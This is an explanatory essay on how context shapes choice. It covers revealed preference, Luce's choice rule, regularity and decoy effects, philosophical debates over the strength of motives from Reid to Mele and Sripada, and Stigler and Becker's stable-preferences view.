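# How context changes preferences and the strength of motives

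## The basic terms and the tests of consistent choice

People and other animals often choose differently among the same options when something else about the situation changes. A shopper who prefers the cheaper of two cameras may buy the more expensive one when a third is on display. Someone who has decided to skip dessert may order it when the dessert trolley comes past. Researchers in philosophy, economics, psychology and neuroscience call such shifts context dependence, but they disagree about what changes. Some hold that a person's motives gain and lose strength from one occasion to the next, while others hold that the motives stay the same and only the circumstances differ. These disciplines also use the same few terms in different senses, so this section begins by defining them.

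### Motives, preferences and goals

A motive is a state that inclines an agent towards some outcome and can help cause an action. Desire is the standard example. On the most widely held theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents it, an organism desires something when it is ready to do whatever it believes will probably bring that thing about. A woman who craves a mango but won't walk to the shop still desires one on this theory, because she would get it if getting it were easier. Without the condition about belief, a person who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter.

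Rival theories hold that the core of desire is pleasure, the appearance of goodness, or the direction of attention. Some philosophers also think that judging an act good or obligatory can move a person who had no prior desire to do it. "Motive" is the safer word for whatever moved someone, since it covers both desires and such judgements.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's own evaluation of one item relative to another. A desire, by contrast, can concern a single thing. Someone can want both tea and coffee but prefer tea, or prefer one of two dental treatments while wanting neither. A preference may also concern only one aspect of the items. Someone looking for a flat may prefer one for its rent and another for its location, and still need a preference all things considered before choosing.

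Utility is the word most likely to mislead. For nineteenth-century economists it meant pleasure, and people preferred whatever gave them more of it. In its modern use it is a number that represents a place in a ranking:

u(A) > u(B) if and only if the agent prefers A to B.

Utilities can be any numbers that put the options in the right order. If someone ranks three holidays, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking as well as 900, 14 and 2, so the gaps between the numbers mean nothing. Theorists use gambles to give the gaps meaning. If a person is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B lies halfway between A and C on that person's scale. Both kinds of utility require a ranking that is complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or ranks them equal) and transitive (whoever ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A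 at least as high as C). On the modern definition, "she chose A because it had more utility" restates her ranking without explaining why she has it.

A goal is the outcome an action aims at. Behaviour is goal-directed when it depends on what the agent expects the action to achieve and on how much the agent currently values that result. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers because the agent has often performed it there, regardless of how much the agent now values the result. For example, people flick the light switch during a power cut. Habits and goal-directed actions can look identical, so researchers test whether the action persists after its outcome has lost its value.

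### Reading preferences off choices

Nobody can observe a preference directly. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without the inner state and define preference through choice. His aim, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, was to tell from a consumer's purchases whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. The idea became known as revealed preference. In its simplest form the rule runs:

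X is at least as good as Y, for this agent, if the agent chose X from some menu that also contained Y.

A menu is the set of options available in a choice. The rule works well as long as the agent's choices from different menus are consistent. Suppose someone takes A from a menu of A and B, but takes B when C is added. The first choice makes A at least as good as B, and the second makes B at least as good as A, so by the rule the person is indifferent between them. Yet this person may have had a definite preference both times, and might have paid a little extra for A the first time and for B the second. In that case, an observer who sees only the choices has inferred an indifference that the person never had.

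Most economists have not followed Samuelson in dropping the mental side of preference entirely, though some still hold that a preference only summarizes a pattern of choice and causes nothing. Philosophers such as Daniel Hausman object that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one argument for Hausman's side, that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. For example, which degree a student picks depends on where she thinks each degree leads as well as on which life she would rather have. Another argument is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which prize they win in a lottery.

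These arguments seem strong enough to treat preference as an attitude and choice as evidence of it. There is also a practical reason to separate the two. If a preference were just the pattern of choice, every change in the pattern would by definition be a change of preference, and nobody could ask whether an agent's attitudes had stayed the same while the circumstances changed.

### What counts as context

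Context is whatever varies while the options themselves stay the same. Six kinds recur in the research:

- the other options on the menu
- the wording, as when a surgeon gives the survival rate of an operation or its death rate
- the method of asking, for instance having people choose between two things or name a price for each
- the agent's bodily state, such as hunger or tiredness
- the cues present, such as the smell of a bakery
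- the delay before the outcome arrives.

Several of these can affect one motive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, a person who wants a child to do well may be more willing to act on that wish when wide awake than when sleepy, and when the benefit comes now rather than in a month. It seems odd to conclude that the person cares less about the child when sleepy.

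Menus are the easiest kind of context to analyze precisely, because an experimenter can add or remove an option and leave the rest unchanged. Theorists have specified conditions that choices should meet if the menu does not affect preferences, and most of the analysis relies on three of them.

### Contraction consistency

Let S and T be menus, with every option in S also in T, and let c(T) stand for the option or options that the agent chooses from T. Contraction consistency, which economists also call property α, is the condition:

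if x is in S, S ⊆ T, and x is in c(T), then x is in c(S).

Under property α, an agent who chooses an option from a large menu also chooses it from any smaller menu that still contains it. A diner who picks the soup from the full menu should also pick it from a shorter lunch menu that includes it. Property β covers ties. If two options are both choosable from a small menu, then on any larger menu that contains the small one, either both are choosable or neither is. Together, the two properties are equivalent to the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, the consistency condition that Samuelson's method needs. Under this axiom, if an agent ever chooses X when Y is available, then X is also choosable from any menu where both are available and Y is choosable.

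Sensible people break the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when her only other option is the last apple in the basket, but who would take the apple if there were also an orange. In another case, a visitor happily stays at a friend's house for tea, but goes home on the next visit when the friend offers tea or cocaine. Both choose reasonably. With an orange in the basket, Erna would not be taking the last piece of fruit, and the visitor learns something about the friend from the offer of cocaine.

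One can defend the condition by treating "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options. This is reasonable in Erna's case. But without some limit on redescription, the condition would forbid nothing, because any two choices become consistent once "A with C present" counts as a different option from "A with C absent". So a breach shows that something about the menu mattered to the agent, but not whether it should have.

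### Luce's rule, independence and regularity

Contraction consistency treats choice as all or nothing, but the same person picks different options from the same menu on different days, and members of a group choose differently from one another. The natural measure is then the choice share, the proportion of choices that go to an option. We write p(x, S) for the share of x when the menu is S.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a fixed positive weight v, and that its share is its weight divided by the total:

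p(x, S) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over every option y in S).

Take three options with weights 3, 2 and 1. With only the first two on the menu, the shares are 3/5 and 2/5. Add the third and they become 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Both of the original options lose, but the ratio between them is 3 to 2 in each menu, because the totals cancel. That constant ratio is the independence of irrelevant alternatives:

p(x, S) / p(y, S) = p(x, T) / p(y, T), for any menus S and T that contain both x and y.

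The converse also holds. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) restates Luce's theorem that an agent behaves as if such weights existed if its choices obey independence and it gives each option some chance against every other. An observer could then estimate one number per option from choices between pairs and use those numbers to predict how often the agent will choose each option from any menu.

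Luce regarded his axiom as a standard of rationality for choices that vary. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues made that claim precise. They proved that the axiom holds exactly when the options an agent ever picks from each menu satisfy the Weak Axiom and the agent breaks ties among those options in proportions that carry over from menu to menu.

Regularity asks for less. Adding an option must never raise the share of an option already there:

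if x is in S and S ⊆ T, then p(x, S) ≥ p(x, T).

Luce's rule guarantees regularity, since a new option increases the total and leaves v(x) unchanged. Any violation of regularity therefore also violates independence, but independence can fail while regularity holds, as *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) notes. Older papers may use these terms differently. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) lists independence and regularity as logically unconnected, but it uses "independence" for a condition equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity, a rule about choices between pairs that is weaker than Luce's requirement of constant ratios.

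Economists often describe regularity as contraction consistency for choices that vary, which is roughly right. But Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, show that regularity can fail even when an agent draws up a shortlist in a way that satisfies contraction consistency and then picks from it by Luce's rule. Suppose, with made-up weights, that x has weight 1, y has 9 and z has 1. From x and y, the agent shortlists both and picks x 10% of the time. When z is added, the agent drops y from the shortlist and picks x 50% of the time. Adding an option has made x more likely to be chosen, which violates regularity, yet the shortlisting satisfies contraction consistency if x and z make the shortlist of every menu they are on. Caliari and Petri prove that regularity holds for every possible set of weights only if the shortlisting also satisfies property β.

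### A worked example

Two flats are for rent. Flat A costs 900 a month and is 50 minutes from work; flat B costs 1,300 and is 20 minutes away. The landlord then adds a third flat, which is either a decoy or a near copy of A. The decoy costs 950 and is 55 minutes away, so it is worse than A on both rent and commute, though still cheaper than B. The near copy costs 905 and is 49 minutes away. All the numbers, including the choice shares in the table, are invented for illustration.

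| Menu | Share of A (%) | Share of B (%) | Share of the added flat (%) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | none | 1.00 |
| A, B and the decoy | 60 | 38 | 2 | 1.58 |
| A, B and the near copy | 28 | 45 | 27 | 0.62 |

Only 2% of renters choose the decoy. Under independence, it would take that 2% equally from flats A and B, leaving each with 49%. Instead, A's share rises from 50% to 60%. This violates independence because the ratio of A's share to B's has changed, and it violates regularity because adding an option has increased the share of an existing one. This is the attraction effect, in which a decoy that is worse than one option (the target) in every respect, but not worse than the other (the competitor) in every respect, draws choices to the target. Here flat A is the target and flat B is the competitor.

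If independence held, the near copy would take its 27% equally from A and B, leaving each with 36.5%. In the table, it takes 22 points from A and only 5 from B. The ratio between A and B has changed again, this time against A, but regularity still holds because neither original flat has risen above 50%. This is the similarity effect, in which an added option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles.

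In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood (2013) describes a third menu effect, the compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often when an added alternative makes it the middle one. For example, adding a flat that costs 600 a month and is 80 minutes from work would make A the middle option.

Whether choices break independence or regularity affects what an observer may conclude about the choosers. A hundred flat-hunters might each have a fixed ranking of the flats, with 28 putting A first, 45 putting B first and 27 putting the near copy first. Of those 27, 22 have A second and 5 have B second. Without the copy, A gets 28 + 22 = 50 and B gets 45 + 5 = 50. These fixed rankings reproduce the similarity effect exactly, without anyone changing their mind. But fixed rankings cannot reproduce the attraction effect, because anyone who ranks A first among three flats also ranks it above B.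 If 60 people choose A with the decoy present, at least 60 should choose it without the decoy, but only 50 do. The same argument applies if one person draws a ranking at random on each occasion, as long as the menu does not affect the draw.

This is why regularity went longest without a known violation. Amos Tversky's work on similarity had undermined independence by 1972, but Luce observed in 1977 that no data had yet violated regularity. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) then reported a violation, the attraction effect. Later experiments have found the effect in some settings but not in others.

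## What it means for one motive to be stronger than another

A diner resolves to skip dessert, then takes one from the trolley. He seems to want it more when it is in front of him than he did an hour earlier. Whether he actually wants it more depends on what makes one motive stronger than another. Many philosophers think that motives help cause actions, and that the stronger motive is the one with more power to cause action.

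### Motives as causes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for the causal view in 1963. He began by noting that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a woman visits her elderly aunt. She is fond of her aunt, and she also knows that regular visitors are likely to inherit money. Both motives recommend the visit equally, but she may have gone only out of fondness. Davidson concluded that the motives differ because her fondness caused the visit and her hope of money did not.

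Similarly, the reasons that justify an action can differ from the reasons that explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* points out that there can be good reasons for an action that nobody performs, in which case there is no action to explain.

A state of mind can cause the same behaviour as a desire without being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief makes him nervous, which makes him prone to serve that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. His state of mind causes the fault in the wrong way to count as a desire, and philosophers have not agreed on how to define the right way.

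Davidson's argument also depends on there being no better account of the difference between the two motives. One rival account is that the woman settled the matter herself by deciding to go for her aunt's sake. On this view, motives are considerations that an agent takes into account, and the agent, rather than the motive, causes the action. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held a view of this kind, and his attack on the idea of a strongest motive is based on it.

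### The law of desire and Reid's objection

If motives are causes, one might compare their strength as one compares forces. This leads to a principle that Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, calls the "law of desire": a person who wants two incompatible things will, other things being equal, pursue the one she wants more, if she acts at all. The "other things" include her beliefs. Someone who most wants to be a concert pianist, but thinks she has no chance, may sensibly apply for a job she wants less.

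Eighteenth-century opponents of free will relied on an earlier form of this law. They argued that every deliberate action has a motive and that the strongest must prevail when motives conflict, so motives determine what the agent does. In *The Liberty of Moral Agents*, the fourth of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), Reid complained that nobody who used this argument had explained what "strongest" meant.

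Reid granted that some motives are easy to compare. When two bribes differ only in amount, the larger one is the stronger motive. But people also have to choose between things like money and fame, which have no common unit. He thought the strength of such motives could be measured only by whether they prevail or by some other standard.

If we measure a motive's strength by whether it prevails, the law that the strongest motive always prevails is true by definition, and nothing follows from it. Whether the diner takes the dessert or refuses it, his choice counts as what he most wanted.

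A defender of the law might answer that a motive prevails because it is stronger. We would then infer the cause from the effect, as we infer which of two weights is heavier from the side of the scale that goes down. Reid replied that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it treats motives as the only causes of action and the agent as a passive scale. He compared motives instead to lawyers arguing before a judge. A ruling for one side doesn't show that it had the more powerful lawyer, because the judge made the decision.

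Reid then proposed two tests of a motive's strength. By what he called the animal test, the stronger of two appetites or passions is the one that we feel takes more effort to resist. Convictions about what one ought to do persuade people without pushing them in this way. By the rational test, the strongest motive is the one most in line with duty and real happiness. The law that the strongest motive always prevails fails on both tests. Someone who admits to an expensive mistake acts on a motive that is stronger by the rational test but usually weaker by the animal test. Someone who gives in to a vice acts on a motive that is weaker by the rational test. Reid believed that the strongest impulse always prevails only in the lower animals, which he thought had no self-control.

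If motives don't settle what people do, Reid needs something else to explain why a person acts on one motive and not another. *Explaining our Choices* (2007) offers an answer on his behalf that appeals to the agent's character and to how much effort it would take to choose what is best. An opponent could say that character and effort are just further causes. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Reid traced character to resolutions that the agent has made, so he would have regarded character as partly the agent's own doing.

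### Strength as a power that may go unused

Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action, replied to Reid's dilemma in work published in 1998 and 2003. He takes the strength of a motive to be, roughly, its causal power to help bring about an attempt to do what it is a motive for doing. In an example of Mele's that Burdman reports, lightning strikes a man and leaves him permanently unable to attempt anything. One of his desires was still the strongest at that moment, although none of them will ever prevail. A motive can therefore be the strongest without prevailing, so the law is more than a definition.

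Reid could hardly object to the idea of an unused power, since he observed in the first of his essays that a man who carries ten pounds may be able to carry twenty. Psychologists have a similar notion. Kruglanski's *On Motivational Readiness* defines readiness as the inclination to act in the service of a desire, "whether or not ultimately realized". The idea of an unused power also helps explain outweighed motives. If motives are causes, it is puzzling what an outweighed motive causes, since the person does something else. On Mele's account, the motive had a real power that a greater one overcame, like that of the losing team in a tug of war.

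This seems to meet the charge of triviality, because a law about which power will win could turn out to be false. Mele suggests that the processes leading from wanting to trying could be biased towards some attempts and against others, so that a weaker motive sometimes wins. But the reply does less to meet Reid's demand for a measure. The usual evidence that a motive was strongest is that the agent acted on it, and an observer with no other evidence cannot test the law. The reply also assumes that motives are causes, which Reid denied, so it needs Davidson's argument or something like it.

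### Doing several things at once, and ties

The exact wording of the law matters. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith, writing in the 1990s, proposed that anyone who acts intentionally wants to do what she is doing more than anything else she thinks she could do at that moment. Mele gave two counterexamples. In the first, Joe most wants to dribble a basketball with his left hand while tossing another into the air with his right. He manages the dribbling but drops the other ball. Kennett and Smith's wording implies that Joe wanted to dribble more than to do anything else, but he most wanted to do both together. In the second, Ann is pedalling an exercise bike, reading an email and listening to the radio, all intentionally. Their wording implies that she wants to do each of these more than the other two, which is impossible.

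In Mele's own version, an agent who acts intentionally does, or at least tries to do, whatever she is most strongly motivated to do at the time. Joe fits this version because he tries to do both things, and Ann does because she most wants the combination, of which pedalling is only a part.

Ties raise a different problem. Reid imagined a man who has to pay out a guinea and has two hundred equally good ones. He pays without difficulty, although he has no motive to choose one coin over another. Reid took such cases to show that people can act without a motive, and he thought it arbitrary to suppose that an unconscious motive had determined which coin the man picked. But the man does have a motive for paying, and it is his strongest, though it doesn't favour any particular coin. A defender of the law can accept this and say that the law rules out acting on the weaker of two motives but makes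 no prediction when they are equal.

Some conflicts that look like ties may not be ties. Joshua Gert argued in 2005 that, for many pairs of conflicting desires, it may be wrong to say either that one is stronger or that they are equal. He suggested that describing a desire's capacity to move someone takes two numbers, neither of which is its strength. One desire could then be higher than another on one number and lower on the other. If Gert is right, the law doesn't apply to these conflicts, because neither desire is stronger.

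### Self-control

People sometimes resist what they most want to do, which is hard to reconcile with the law. In an interview with Big Think, Mele described a student who ranks studying above going to a party, but feels a greater pull towards the party. If he is most strongly motivated to go, then by the law he won't try to restrain himself, because restraint is not what he is most motivated to do. If he is most strongly motivated to study, he will study and won't need restraint. So self-control seems either impossible or unnecessary.

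Planning ahead avoids the puzzle. Someone who expects to be tempted to go to the pub on Friday can email her friends on Wednesday to say she will be working, so that she would look foolish if she turned up. When she sends the email, she is doing what she most wants to do at that time. The puzzle is about self-control at the moment of temptation.

Kennett and Smith concluded that self-control while tempted is not something a person does. For example, a picture of cookies as lumps of fat may come to mind unbidden and weaken the desire to eat one before the person acts on it.

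Mele thinks that an attempt at self-control can be an action. A man watching golf on television when he believes he should be working can try to talk himself into getting up while he goes on watching. People also don't always act at once on what they most want to do. Just as a driver about to turn left can still stop when a dog runs into the road, someone holding a cookie may have time to tell himself "Stop!" Mele holds that when this works, it changes which motive is strongest. By the time the man puts the cookie down, he is no longer most strongly motivated to eat it, so his action is consistent with the law that people do what they are most strongly motivated to do.

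Chandra Sripada rejected this view in 2012. He divides the mind into a deliberative system and an emotional system, and holds that only the deliberative system can use willpower. Willpower works through regulatory processes that suppress an unwanted desire, so the outcome of a conflict depends on those processes as well as on the strength of the desires. A weaker desire can win if it triggers enough suppression of its rival, even though the rival remains stronger throughout. Sripada concludes that the law doesn't hold when people use willpower. Reid had similarly suggested that a power to act without a motive could combine with a weaker motive to outweigh a stronger one.

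Sripada's evidence comes from exposure therapy, in which patients confront what they fear. His example is Paul, who was once so afraid of heights that he passed up his ideal job because it meant using a glass lift. After a dozen sessions, Paul climbs down the fire escape of a tall building in a harness. During such sessions his distress may rise above 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Sripada infers that Paul's strongest desire throughout the descent is to get away.

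Mele is not persuaded. Paul could not face a lift before the therapy and can now climb down a building, so the therapy may have changed the balance of his motives. The scale measures how distressed he feels, and patients in this kind of therapy learn not to treat the physical signs of fear as signs of danger. Paul could therefore be very distressed and still be slightly more motivated to take the next step than to stop. Mele also doubts that willpower belongs only to the deliberative system. A boy who thinks it would be wrong to break into a house may master his fear and break in anyway, and he seems to be using willpower against his own judgement.

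The evidence doesn't settle whether weaker desires ever win, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as strength. If strength is the power to bring about an attempt, and the "weaker" desire brings one about by engaging regulation, one could count that regulation as part of the desire's strength, in which case it wasn't weaker. Sripada avoids this by separating a desire's own power from that of the regulatory processes. The distinction is reasonable, but to show that weaker desires ever win, he would need to measure one without the other, and distress ratings don't do that.

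### Felt, evaluative and motivational strength

The felt account equates a motive's strength with how intensely it is felt, which would make the dispute over Paul easy to settle. It suits hunger and craving well, but Burdman gives several cases that it doesn't suit. A psychiatrist feels her attraction to a patient more intensely than her wish to do right and keep her career, but the wish may still be the stronger desire. A father who expects to see his daughter soon may hardly feel his desire to see her while he works. He would feel it acutely if he came to think he might never see her again, though he wouldn't want to see her any more than he does now. One could instead measure strength by the pleasure of getting what one wants, but a depressed friend may want you to succeed and feel no joy when you do.

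An evaluative account ties the strength of a desire to how good the desired thing seems to the agent. In one version, strength depends on how firmly the agent believes that the thing is good. This can't be quite right, since someone may be certain that a peppermint would be pleasant but want one only mildly. Burdman raises other problems. Infants and animals want things, but it is doubtful that they judge what is good. And a man who thinks he deserves nothing good may strongly want bad things to happen to him.

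Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory avoids these problems by making the evaluation implicit. On their theory, wanting something means being built so that representing it contributes to the brain signals that drive learning from reward. The larger the reward the thing constitutes, the stronger the desire. The man who thinks he deserves nothing can then treat something as a reward even though he judges it to be bad. Burdman objects that on this theory no desire is ever conscious, which is hard to believe, and that the power to shape learning is only one of the things we mean by strength.

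Mele's account is motivational, since it identifies strength with the power to produce attempts. Burdman accepts that this is an important kind of strength but thinks the account leaves out others. For example, a mathematician may badly want a conjecture to be true, though she can do nothing to make it true. Mele can reply by limiting the account to desires to act. But the account also covers only desires that are active at a particular moment, and people have standing desires as well, such as a student's desire to graduate, which she still has when she is asleep.

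According to Burdman, standing desires can be strong in two further ways. One is persistence, or how long a desire lasts and how well it survives setbacks. Professional athletes go on wanting to compete despite years of training, strict diets and stress. The other is recurrence, or how often the desire returns. A teenager who wants an electric guitar thinks about it several times a day and finds the thought hard to put away. Recurrence may matter a great deal in addiction, because people can often resist a single craving, but cravings that keep coming back are much harder to resist.

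Burdman concludes that strength has several dimensions, none more basic than the others. Which one matters depends on why we are asking. Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, sees a related problem for someone deliberating about what she most wants to do. Motivational force and felt intensity both seem relevant, but if strength consists in these, her question often has no determinate answer.

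These cases show that "strong" has several ordinary meanings, but those meanings are not equally useful for explaining choices. A person can have a desire forty times a day and never act on it, so someone who says that people act on their strongest desire can't mean the one that recurs most. They must mean the one with the most motivational strength, and feeling, evaluation and recurrence are at best evidence of that.

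### When strength seems to vary with context

Suppose the diner refuses dessert on Monday and takes it on Tuesday. The accounts differ on what must have changed if his desire was stronger on Tuesday, and according to some, it may not have been stronger.

| Account | What would make the desire stronger on Tuesday | How he could give in without a stronger desire |
|---|---|---|
| Felt | He feels it more intensely | He gives in to a feeling no more intense than Monday's |
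| Evaluative (explicit) | He is more convinced that dessert is good | He acts against his judgement |
| Motivational (Mele) | It has more power to make him try to get dessert | His motive for abstaining has weakened |
| Regulatory (Sripada) | Its own power has grown, apart from any regulation | He used willpower on Monday but not on Tuesday |
| Reid's | It takes more effort to resist | He decides differently |

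Whether a desire has become stronger can depend on which account of strength we use. Juliano and Brandon found in 1998 that smokers reported more craving when they believed they would soon be able to smoke. On the felt account, their desire became stronger. Burdman thinks only the feeling changed. On the motivational account, we can't tell from the reports whether the desire became stronger, because the expectation might also have made the smokers readier to go and get a cigarette.

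The motivational account does make clear how a change in a motive differs from a change in its expression. Packing a glass in foam makes it less likely to break but no less fragile, whereas toughening the glass makes it less fragile. Similarly, a smoker on a long flight may be as strongly motivated to smoke as ever but have no opportunity. Hunger probably does change the motive, since a hungry person will go to more trouble for the same meal. The dessert trolley would change it too if, as Neil Sinhababu argues, desires grow stronger when their objects are vivid. Some philosophers hold that a consideration can motivate in one context but not in another, in which case the diner might have had a motive on Tuesday that he lacked on Monday.

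An observer can't tell from the two choices alone why the diner chose differently. His desire for dessert may have grown, his motive for abstaining may have weakened, or his willpower or beliefs may have changed while both motives stayed the same. To tell these explanations apart, the observer needs a measure of strength that doesn't depend on which motive won, as Reid said. One possible measure is how far the diner would walk for the same dessert on a day when he had no reason to refuse it.

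## The view that preferences are stable and only the situation differs

On the view that preferences are stable, people have a fixed ranking of the outcomes they ultimately care about, and most apparent changes in what they want come from changes in the prices they face, their skills and their information. A diner who refuses dessert on Monday and takes it on Tuesday may want the same things on both days. Perhaps the dessert was cheaper on Tuesday, or he had since heard that it was good. Motives can still gain and lose strength on this view. The diner's desire for the dessert can grow when he hears that it is good, because the desire depends on what he expects from it, but his ranking of good desserts, bad desserts and money stays the same.

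### Prices and skills instead of tastes

The best-known defence of this view is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the economists Stigler and Becker (1977). The title is an old saying that there is no disputing about tastes, which people usually take as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker proposed instead that we don't argue about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

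Their reason was mainly methodological. If an economist explains a rise in concert-going by saying that people have come to like music more, the inquiry ends there. An economist who rules out that explanation has to keep looking for a change in incomes or prices, including prices that are hard to see.

To find the hidden prices, Stigler and Becker treat a household as a small producer. People don't want a concert ticket for its own sake. They combine it with time and skill to produce something they do care about, the enjoyment of music, and only these final products enter the utility function:

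U = U(Z₁, ..., Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills and other inputs).

Each product has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. This price can change even when shop prices stay the same.

For example, Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds skill. Suppose an hour of music gives a novice 2 units of enjoyment and an experienced listener 4. A unit takes the novice 30 minutes and the experienced listener 15, so the experienced listener consumes more of it, just as people buy more of a good when its price falls.

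With heroin, exposure has the opposite effect, because past use reduces the euphoria each dose produces. Suppose a dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 a year later. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 now needs 1.6 doses instead of 1. Heroin use has risen even though euphoria has become more expensive and the user consumes less of it. This happens only if the user gives up little euphoria as its price rises. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price causes the addiction, whereas most people assume that the addiction causes the insensitivity. They also predict that a tax will have little effect on addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods and a large effect on their use of beneficially addictive ones, such as music.

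They explain some habits by the cost of making decisions. Suppose that finding the cheapest seller costs C, the good costs p, and the price a shopper pays rises by a fraction δ with each purchase after the last search. The cheapest plan is to search again after every r purchases, where approximately

r = √(2C / δp).

If a search costs 5, the good costs 10 and δ is 1%, r is 10. A shopper on this plan goes back to the same seller nine times without looking elsewhere. She does this to avoid the cost of searching, though it looks like habit.

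On their account, advertising changes what people believe they are getting. If an advertisement persuades buyers, rightly or wrongly, that a necklace brings more prestige than they had thought, prestige seems cheaper and they may buy more necklaces.

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly, and they called it "trivial" because it only requires economists to apply their standard reasoning as widely as possible. The account is weakest where it relies on hidden skills. If the only sign that someone has become better at enjoying music is that she listens to more of it, then saying that her skill grew explains no more than saying that her taste grew. The account does better where it makes a prediction that could fail, as it does about taxes. It also leaves a good deal unexplained, and Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation of why some people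 become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

Their examples develop over months or years, whereas menu effects appear immediately. Adding a decoy to a list of flats doesn't change anyone's income or skills, or the rent of the other flats. A defender of stable preferences needs another explanation of why the decoy matters.

### What a menu tells the chooser

One possibility is that people learn something from the menu. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described the standard case in *Games and Decisions* (1957). A man in an unfamiliar restaurant is offered salmon or steak and chooses salmon. When the waiter returns to say that there are also frog legs, the man switches to steak. He chose steak from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates contraction consistency. He doesn't want frog legs, but he takes them as a sign that the restaurant probably cooks steak well.

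We can put made-up numbers on this. Salmon is worth 6 to him wherever he eats it. Steak is worth 10 in a good restaurant and 0 in a bad one. Before he sees the menu, he thinks the chance that the restaurant is good is 0.4. He also believes that 80% of good restaurants and 10% of bad ones list frog legs. By Bayes' rule, if the menu includes them, the probability that the restaurant is good is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.32 / 0.38 ≈ 0.84.

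If it doesn't include them, the probability is

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 0.13.

| Menu | Chance that the restaurant is good | Expected value of steak | Value of salmon | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon and steak | 0.13 | 1.3 | 6 | Salmon |
| Salmon, steak and frog legs | 0.84 | 8.4 | 6 | Steak |

His values are the same in both rows, and only his belief about the restaurant has changed. Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, claim that no assignment of fixed utilities to the dishes can explain his behaviour. This is true if steak must have the same utility everywhere. They also propose giving up absolute utilities altogether, but the example doesn't require that. In the numbers above, steak in a good restaurant has one fixed utility and steak in a bad restaurant has another, and those are the outcomes he cares about.

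The explanation also predicts that the man will still order steak if the waiter returns once more to say that the frog legs have run out. His choice is again between salmon and steak, but he still believes that the kitchen is good.

Shoppers can learn about their own needs, as well as about the goods, from the options on offer. Someone buying her first hiking boots may not know how sturdy a pair she needs, but may know she walks about as much as most people. If shops stock what hikers tend to buy, the middle pair is a sensible guess. When the shop adds a sturdier and more expensive pair, the middle of the range moves up, and so does her guess. This would produce the compromise effect, and *Extending Compromise Effect Models* credits an explanation of this type to Birger Wernerfelt (1995).

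Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, adds sellers to the analysis. He shows that buyers with stable preferences can display both the compromise effect and choice overload, in which a larger range puts people off buying, when they can infer something relevant to their choice from a firm's range. Firms can take advantage of these inferences. In the case of the compromise effect, they introduce "premium loss leaders", expensive products that increase demand for the rest of the range.

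Some evidence suggests that real shoppers reason this way. In three controlled experiments and one natural experiment, Bertini and Wathieu found that people would pay more for high-quality products, and less for low-quality ones, when they saw them in a crowded range than in a sparse one. They suggest that buyers who are unsure how much quality matters see a crowded range as a sign that other people care about small differences in quality, and so conclude that quality matters. The results fit this account, but they might also arise because a crowded range makes differences in quality easier to notice.

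In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997), Drazen Prelec, Wernerfelt and Florian Zettelmeyer tried to measure how much of a context effect inference explains. They ran a standard context-effect experiment and also asked participants where they thought the available products lay on a scale of price and quality. From those answers they calculated how large the effect would be if inference were its only cause. For the products they used, inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect, so something else must explain the remaining third.

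### Using other options to check a difficult estimate

Someone can know every fact about two flats and still struggle to say which is better, because it is hard to weigh rent against travelling time. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that a third option can help with the comparison, even if it provides no new facts about the other two.

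Their simplest argument needs no psychology. Take flats A and B and a decoy D, and suppose that a renter has no idea how good any of them is, except that A is better than D. Without D, the chance that A is better than B is 1/2. With D, there are six possible orders of the three flats, all equally likely at first, and A beats D in three of them:

- A, B, D
- A, D, B
- B, A, D.

A is better than B in two of these three orders, so the chance that A is better has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Knowing that A is better than another option is a reason to rate it more highly, just as a tennis player who has won a match is a better bet than one who hasn't played.

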